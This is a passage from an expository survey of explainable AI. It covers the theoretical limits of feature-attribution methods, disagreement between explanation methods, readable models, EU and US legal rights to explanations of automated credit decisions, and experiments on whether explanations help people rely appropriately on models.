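The result holds for SHAP, even though SHAP averages over the whole population, because an applicant's scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with her. If the lender measures features finely, hardly anyone else has exactly her income or debts. A deep tree can isolate the few inputs that do and give them whatever outputs produce the required scores, without changing the predictions for other people. This is true even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. The applicant then learns how much an income of $50,000 contributed, but not how much $50,001 would have.

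Limits on the model help because they prevent abrupt changes. Suppose the slope of the lender's curve, measured in percentage points per $1,000, can change by at most 0.02 for every $1,000 of income. A $10,000 raise would then take the applicant from 60% to 70%, give or take one point, and a $30,000 raise would take her to 90%, give or take nine points. Limiting only the slope itself would not be enough, because the slope could still change right next to her income. A shallow tree is limited by its number of leaves, since a tree with at most three tests in a row has at most eight different outputs.

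The lender could also guarantee that the gradient changes by no more than a stated amount within a stated distance of the applicant's record. That would make the gradient informative for any smooth model with a limited slope. An anchor without exceptions and a provably nearest counterfactual are also informative because each covers a whole region. Ordinary software rarely provides such guarantees, and outsiders would have to test many individual cases to check them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries an auditor needs to check whether a provider's explanations are consistent with its decisions.

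An applicant who wants to know what a raise would do is asking about a different input, so it is not enough to object that a local explanation is only supposed to describe one decision. A stronger objection is that a trained network is not an arbitrary smooth function. Training may favour gentle curves, in which case gradients could be quite informative in practice. The theorems don't rule this out, but the developer would have to show that the model curves gently. The theorems also don't measure how informative an explanation is, so nobody can yet use them to decide how much curvature is acceptable.

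### Scores that cannot show the direction

People often use a feature's attribution to judge whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether the output depends on the feature at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large group of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, using the scores to answer either question is no more reliable than guessing.

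The argument is easiest to follow with one feature. Because of completeness, a single feature gets the whole difference between the output and the baseline output. Here are two models of the chance of repaying, for an applicant who earns $40,000 and a baseline of zero income:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0% |
| $30,000 | 45% | 90% |
| $40,000 | 60% | 60% |
| $50,000 | 75% | 30% |

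Her income has an integrated gradient of 60 percentage points under both models. A raise would help her under model A but harm her under model B, and the score does not show which model the lender uses.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible. For any score and any behaviour of the model near the input, there is a model that has both. Suppose a rule uses the score to recognise models whose output rises with the feature, and is right about every such model with a probability of at least $p$. If it is right about every model whose output falls with a probability of at least $q$, then

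$$p + q \le 1.$$

A coin toss, which ignores the score, already achieves $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

The theorem requires the method to satisfy completeness and to be linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood in question, as a baseline of zero income does, and the lender must use a type of model that can bend, as model B does at an income of $30,000. ReLU networks of moderate size can bend this way, but a linear model cannot, and its scores do reveal the direction.

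Since $p$ and $q$ are guarantees for every possible model, the theorem alone does not show how often scores mislead people about ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five data tables and three image sets, changed single features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the real effects with the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but not on the images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they are weaker evidence about heatmaps that people read one region at a time.

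The gradient always shows whether the output responds to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even there, because they also depend on a distant baseline. But the gradient doesn't show how small the neighbourhood has to be, which limits its advantage.

The most reliable remedy is to run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it would take to detect whether changing ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, by up to 5% changes the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such a dependence with a probability of over 90% and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. An applicant who wants to test one particular change needs only one run.

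Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that LIME and Shapley values are unreliable for detecting locally important features, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

### Methods that disagree about one model

Developers who are unsure about one method often try another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models, and 22 of them almost always used several methods for the same prediction. Twenty-one of the 25 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

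Almost all of them thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, since LIME produces the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP divides up a difference in output. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures of agreement. The simplest is the overlap between the $k$ highest-scoring features of two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$:

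$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

If one method ranks income, debts and years in the job highest, and another ranks debts, income and age highest, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, which counts only features in the same position, is 0.

Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on four data sets and found that the explanations often disagreed. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Disagreement can be extreme. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.137 between LIME and SHAP when both were applied to the same neural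 network for detecting attacks on computer networks, so the two rankings were slightly opposed.

When two explanations disagree, at least one must be wrong only if both estimate the same quantity. For example, if two runs of Kernel SHAP with the same background records give different scores, at least one estimate is inaccurate. But different methods usually estimate different quantities. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a simpler function to the model, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of fit. For the saturated function in the section on gradients, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 and the integrated gradient is 1. Both are correct, because a small change to $x$ does not affect the output but the whole change from the baseline does.

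The data scientist with the bankruptcy case wanted to know whether the model treated the bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan. That question can mean several things. If it means "would the model have approved the same application without the bankruptcy?", it has at most one right answer, which can be found by running the model. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond single-model XAI* that it is virtually impossible to choose between conflicting methods because nobody knows the correct explanation, but this is true only while the question is vague.

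Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are correct. In tests by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, versions of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients that used the same rule to choose a reference input had correlations above 0.91 on three of four data sets. Methods that share a reference input also share any error that comes from it.

### Equally good models with different reasons

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, three times each. For each test case on which all five models made the same prediction (about 68% of cases), the study compared the SHAP scores of all ten pairs of models. The rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons.

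The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both XGBoost (one of the tree-based models) and the logistic regression rated as high-risk, XGBoost relied most on prior convictions and the logistic regression relied most on age. This is partly because the models can represent different patterns. In a linear model, the SHAP score for a defendant's age depends only on how far that age is from the average. A tree can treat age differently for people with many prior convictions and people with none.

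Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the main cause of the disagreement, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In one experiment, pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. XGBoost does no random sampling with its default settings, so the seeds probably had no effect and the study was comparing copies of one model. For neural networks, where the seed does matter, 34% of same-type pairs had correlations below 0.5, not far from the 40% to 49% for pairs of different types. The study also used different SHAP software for trees and for logistic regression. When it used LIME for all the models, on five data sets, the gap between same-type and different-type pairs shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

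The two explanations may both be correct, since each describes its own model, and only one of those models is used to judge the defendant. But neither explanation shows that age or a criminal record actually makes this person likely to reoffend. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin argue that the same is true in science, where even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can only suggest hypotheses about the world, which need outside evidence.

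Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the correlations between several models' explanations of a case and treating the explanation as tentative when the average is low. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. The average correlation measures whether the explanation depends on the choice of model, much as self-consistency does for predictions. Vascotto and colleagues instead average the explanation scores across three types of model. If a feature raises one model's output and lowers another's, its average score may be close to zero even though both models use it. The averaged scores therefore don't describe any of the three models, including the one that made the decision.

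### From a few explained cases to the whole model

An explanation of one prediction can be wrong about the model's general behaviour, just as a global ranking of features can be wrong about one person. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) illustrates this with a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one positive review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a high score of 0.48 and the word "for" a score of −0.02. These scores do not establish that the model generally relies on strongly positive words and ignores words such as "for" and "the".

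Zhou and colleagues turned these impressions into rules and tested them on the whole data set. Only 3.1% of words at least as positive as "memorable" had a score of 0.48 or more. To make the rule right about 90% of the time, they had to lower the minimum score to −0.01, so it showed little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive review. The other rule, that common function words have scores between −0.05 and 0.05, held for 64% of those words.

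Three numbers measure the quality of a rule. Coverage is the share of words to which the rule applies, validity is how often it holds, and sharpness is how much it narrows down the possible scores. The first rule about positive words covered 1.6% of all words and was very sharp (99.8%) but almost never valid. The looser version was 90.4% valid but only 28.6% sharp. A claim about a model is useful only if it is both reasonably valid and reasonably sharp, and a few examples cannot show whether it is.

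Explaining more cases helps to test a general rule, but progress is slow. If a rule holds in 30 explained cases chosen at random, it may still fail in up to about 10% of all cases (at 95% confidence). Developers also tend to look at cases that interest them, which are not a random sample. Even a well-tested rule about SHAP scores describes only the scores, so it does not overcome the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Günther and colleagues note that for the kinds of model whose single explanations are uninformative, collecting many explanations does not help.

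### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read, such as a short scoring table or a shallow decision tree, where the calculation itself is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model is often a simpler model that imitates the original. The explanation is misleading wherever the two differ, and if they never differed, the simpler model could replace the original.

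Using a readable model would be a poor choice if it made many more mistakes than an opaque one. Jessica's statistics blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse* describes how Rudin and Radin entered a competition to explain an opaque model and found that a readable one could do the job. The post also quotes the argument that a large Rashomon set makes it likely that some readable model is among the best. Developers can check for a large Rashomon set with little effort by training several types of model. If many of them are about equally accurate, a readable one may be too.

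The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies. In Thackshanaramana's study, logistic regression had an average accuracy of 79.2% over the 24 data sets, compared with 82.7% for XGBoost. That is 35 more mistakes per 1,000 people, which could be serious in medicine. But all the models had default settings, and logistic regression is one of the simplest readable models. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia patients did slightly better than random forests. A reader of the blog post, who estimates the fire risk of electricity poles, reported that logistic regression performed as well as more complicated models. These are individual cases, so a developer still has to measure the difference in accuracy for each task.

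Even among readable models, several equally accurate ones may use different features, and the people they classify differently have the same complaint as before. Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% using linear classifiers of a readable type. However, experts can inspect the candidate models and reject those that make no sense, as a doctor would reject one in which asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia.

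Simple models are usually much less accurate on photographs, speech and ordinary text. For these tasks, the theorems suggest a partial alternative, which is to use a complex model with low curvature. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that are accurate despite their low curvature. Nobody could understand such a network by inspecting it, but its gradients would be informative about nearby images, and its developer could state how near an image has to be for this to hold.

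## What the law asks of an explanation and whether explanations help people

A refused applicant usually wants an explanation so that she can decide whether to dispute the refusal. European law gives her a right to one for the same reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge an automated decision (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025).

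### A refused phone contract

The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. It refused her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to the customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more, and lost in 2019. It still gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had been told enough.

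The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the assessment that led to the refusal had found the opposite. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that she needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

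The CJEU took a different view of what CK needed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to the Court, this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. CK must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the company can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough for her.

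The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of how credit scoring generally works would not be enough. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score CK received, the agency must explain the difference.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. The CJEU replied that she can check her personal data under another part of the same article, but it did not require that she be able to verify the explanation. This is a weakness, because a lender can choose true counterfactuals that never mention race. A SAFE Finance Blog post questions whether the Court's reading of "meaningful information" helps consumers. Most applicants could do little with a formula, but a consumer group's statistician could run it on thousands of invented applications.

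The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An expert may therefore get to examine the formula even if the applicant never does. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

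### Decisions that a person makes with a model's help

These GDPR rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing. A credit agency could once argue that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision, but the bank did not know how the agency calculated it. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

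For loans, the EU's new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), goes further. Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. The applicant can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. Member states have had to apply national laws implementing the directive since 20 November 2026.

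The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that extends beyond lending. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system if the decision significantly affects her and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This is less than the CJEU requires under the GDPR, since an employer might satisfy it without describing how the model treated the applicant's data. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision.

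### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards that companies need were late. The National Law Review names credit assessment among the uses affected. The general start date did not move, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum notes in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The dates now look like this:

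| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Explanation of the procedure and principles applied in a solely automated decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Explanation and human review of a partly or wholly automated credit assessment | 20 November 2026 |
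| AI Act, Articles 11 and 13, for listed uses such as credit | Technical documentation for authorities and instructions for the system's users | 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but Article 113 of the Act now postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and that nobody can therefore use the Article 86 right.

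The Act will apply to a high-risk system put into service before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exemption also covers Article 86. A private lender could therefore keep an old system outside the Act for years if routine retraining does not count as a significant change. Its applicants would still have their rights under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

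In a separate bill, the European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR's article on automated decisions. A draft from the EU's member governments appears to have removed those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### Accuracy for "specific persons"

The rules described so far concern the reasons for a decision, but Articles 11 and 13 of the AI Act also deal with how well a system performs. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that an overall accuracy figure does not satisfy these articles. Under Article 11, a developer must document for the authorities the system's degrees of accuracy for "specific persons". Under Article 13, it must tell the organisations that use the system about its performance for specific persons "when appropriate". The Commission has also told the bodies writing the technical standards not to equate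 accuracy in the Act with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure of performance.

Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that developers should give these organisations a tool to calculate the conflict ratio for each person they assess. They admit that this goes beyond the organisations' current duties and that the Act does not say how to choose the people in question.

Both provisions of the Act refer to specific persons "or groups of persons", but the paper's quotations leave out the last four words. A developer could therefore claim to have complied by reporting accuracy separately for women, men and several age groups, even though these figures would still be averages. The paper's argument shows that measuring disagreement between models is one reasonable way to comply, but not that the Act requires it.

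Article 13 also requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This helps a bank's employees, who may or may not pass the information on to the applicant.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the principal ones. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. However, the regulation's official commentary says that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

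The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just qualified. Suppose she has 10 points for income and 6 for years in her job, and needs 20 in total:

| | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 10 | 6 |
| Average of all applicants | 12 | 6 |
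| Average of those who just qualified | 11 | 9 |

The applicant falls short only on income when compared with all applicants, but mainly on years in her job when compared with those who just qualified. The lender can lawfully give either as the main reason, and she would not know which comparison it had used. Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend on a baseline in the same way.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation. In November 2025 the bureau proposed changes to the regulation's provisions on discrimination and special lending programmes, but not to the requirement to state reasons.

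### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

European and American legal requirements are both based on the assumption that people can do something useful with an explanation. People hope, for example, that it will reveal a shortcut the model uses that no one thought to test for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added an artificial signal, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to dog photographs and X-rays, and trained models that demonstrably relied on it. They then tried three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, scores for concepts that a person defined, and rankings of influential training examples.

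Someone who does not know about the signal has no reason to look for inputs that contain it, and in this situation the explanations were ineffective at revealing the shortcut. The blurred background was especially hard to detect, which makes sense because a heatmap can mark a region but cannot show that its blurriness matters. The attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on the signal when it did not.

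An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and another group of colleagues showed 54 people the predictions and heatmaps of several dog-breed classifiers, some deliberately defective, and asked whether they would recommend each one for sale. The participants judged the classifiers mainly by their predictions and failed to identify the defective ones from the heatmaps.

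Heatmaps were more useful when the shortcut was easy to see. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked 1,150 people to predict an image classifier's answers. Heatmaps helped with a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and with one that identified leaves. They did not help with a harder task with varied everyday photographs. The husky result agrees with the smaller experiment by the developers of LIME. In both cases, the misleading feature was large and visible in the pictures that people saw.

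Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a test that was closer to real use. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw some cases without AI advice, some with advice from an ordinary model, and some with advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw heatmaps.

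| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 9.1 points lower |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did only 2.3 points better than those who did not, even though the heatmaps should have helped by marking parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis. The confidence interval for this difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with one large enough to undo the harm. About two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might improve the result.

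### Predicting the model and noticing its mistakes

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output and recognise when it is likely to be wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that being able to predict a model's output does not guarantee being able to recognise its mistakes. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its full calculation or only its answer. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

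People who saw the full calculation with two features were best at predicting the model's answer, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see the calculation were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the odd combination. A follow-up experiment supports this, because the disadvantage disappeared when people received a warning about the unusual features.

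The model was linear and its own calculation was the explanation, so an unfaithful explanation method can't have caused the result. An expert who inspects a readable model before anyone uses it may well find a fault, as the doctors did with asthma, but this result suggests that a person who works through many predictions with the calculation on the screen may do worse than someone who sees only the answers.

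*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five post-hoc methods, with mixed results. Participants predicted a model's output before and after seeing explanations, giving more than 2,100 responses. LIME clearly helped with tables of data, and a method that compares the input with typical examples helped people predict how the output would respond to changes in the input. The study found no other clear benefit. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help, so a developer cannot find a useful explanation by asking users which they like.

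*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of image predictions with nearly 1,000 people. It compared Grad-CAM with three kinds of networks that have explanations built in, two of which justify a prediction by showing similar parts of training images. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. On average, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw explanations for several possible answers and also struggled to choose the right answer.

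### Trust and correct reliance

A convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept a prediction. Whether this is good for them depends on how often the prediction is right. Suppose a model advises on a yes-or-no question and is right in a share $p$ of cases. A person accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Their joint accuracy is

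$$pa + (1-p)(1-b).$$

The first term counts the right answers she accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers she corrects. Suppose an explanation makes her more willing to accept both:

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Joint accuracy if the model is 80% accurate | Joint accuracy if the model is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 85% | 50% | 78% | 71% |
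| With explanation | 95% | 80% | 80% | 65% |

With the better model, the explanation raises joint accuracy by two points, and an experiment that reported only this figure would count it as a success. But out of 1,000 people, the model is wrong about 200, and the explanation cuts the number of them whose mistakes she corrects from 100 to 40. With the weaker model, the same change in her behaviour does harm overall. Joint accuracy exceeds the model's own only if she corrects more wrong answers than she rejects right ones:

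$$(1-p)(1-b) > p(1-a).$$

An explanation therefore needs to increase acceptance of right answers without doing the same for wrong ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested for it in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose models about as accurate as the participants, which gave each a chance to correct the other. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. In some conditions, a person wrote the explanation, so poor software can't account for the whole result.

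Advice from the model helped, and in some tasks people and model together did better than either alone. Adding explanations did not increase this benefit, but made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right. One version gave reasons for the two most likely answers when the model was unsure. This should have encouraged people to think again, but it did no better than showing the model's confidence.

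Studies in which explanations appear to improve decisions often compare people who have a model with explanations to people who have no model. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model's advice in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People performed better with explained advice than with no advice, but there was no detectable improvement over advice alone.

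A larger meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the system explained its output made no significant difference. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision rather than creating something. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either, perhaps because people knew when to overrule the AI. The average covers very different tasks and explanations, so it does not rule out that explanations help in some cases.

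In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) report a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That may satisfy a company that wants customers to accept its decisions, but a customer whose case the model got wrong would be better off trusting it less.

Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw local explanations, which marked the relevant part of the image, and others saw global explanations, which compared the image with typical ones. When the advice was right, physicians with local explanations were more accurate, but they were also quicker to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong.

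Explanations can also affect which mistakes people correct. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to judge someone's occupation from a short biography and a model's prediction. When the explanation highlighted words associated with gender, people overruled more of the predictions that matched gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted more wrong predictions that matched stereotypes. Neither kind of explanation helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. A lender's explanations that mention only income and debts might likewise make a biased model look fair.

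### Written explanations from language models

Fluent text can be particularly persuasive. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The two were about equally helpful overall, and the explanations were faster to use. But people tended to believe the explanations even when they were wrong. Showing arguments for and against a claim reduced this problem but was no more helpful than the passages alone.

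*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes people rely on a language model's answers. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a model's responses. Supporting details made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Readers who don't know the answer can still notice a contradiction or check a source.

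### When explanations do help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person check whether the answer is right. An explanation that shows the path through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the path. A list of the important words in a review rarely helps, because the person must still read the review to check the answer.

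Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw an explanation. In easy mazes, explanations hardly changed how often people accepted wrong suggestions, since they could solve the maze themselves. In hard mazes, a highlighted path reduced this overreliance, because checking the path took far less effort than finding one. Explanations that were harder to read helped less, and people were more careful when a correct answer earned them more money. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so overreliance is not simply a fixed weakness of judgement.

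The way a system presents its advice also affects how much people rely on it when it is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. All three designs are meant to make people think for themselves, and taken together they reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing an explanation alone. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses a design by customer satisfaction would probably choose a less protective one. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than others.

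Article 14 of the AI Act partly addresses this risk. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. For the listed uses, this duty also starts in December 2027. The experiments suggest that awareness alone may not be enough, and that employees' time, information and incentive to check a case matter more.

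Most participants in these experiments were advising or deciding with a model's help. A refused applicant has more reason than they did to check an explanation, and she knows facts about herself that the lender may not. If the lender says it recorded two missed payments, she can check this against her bank statements. She cannot use the statements to check whether the lender gave the missed payments a sensible weight, or whether she would have repaid. None of these experiments measured whether explanations help people challenge wrong decisions successfully, which is the purpose the CJEU gave for them.
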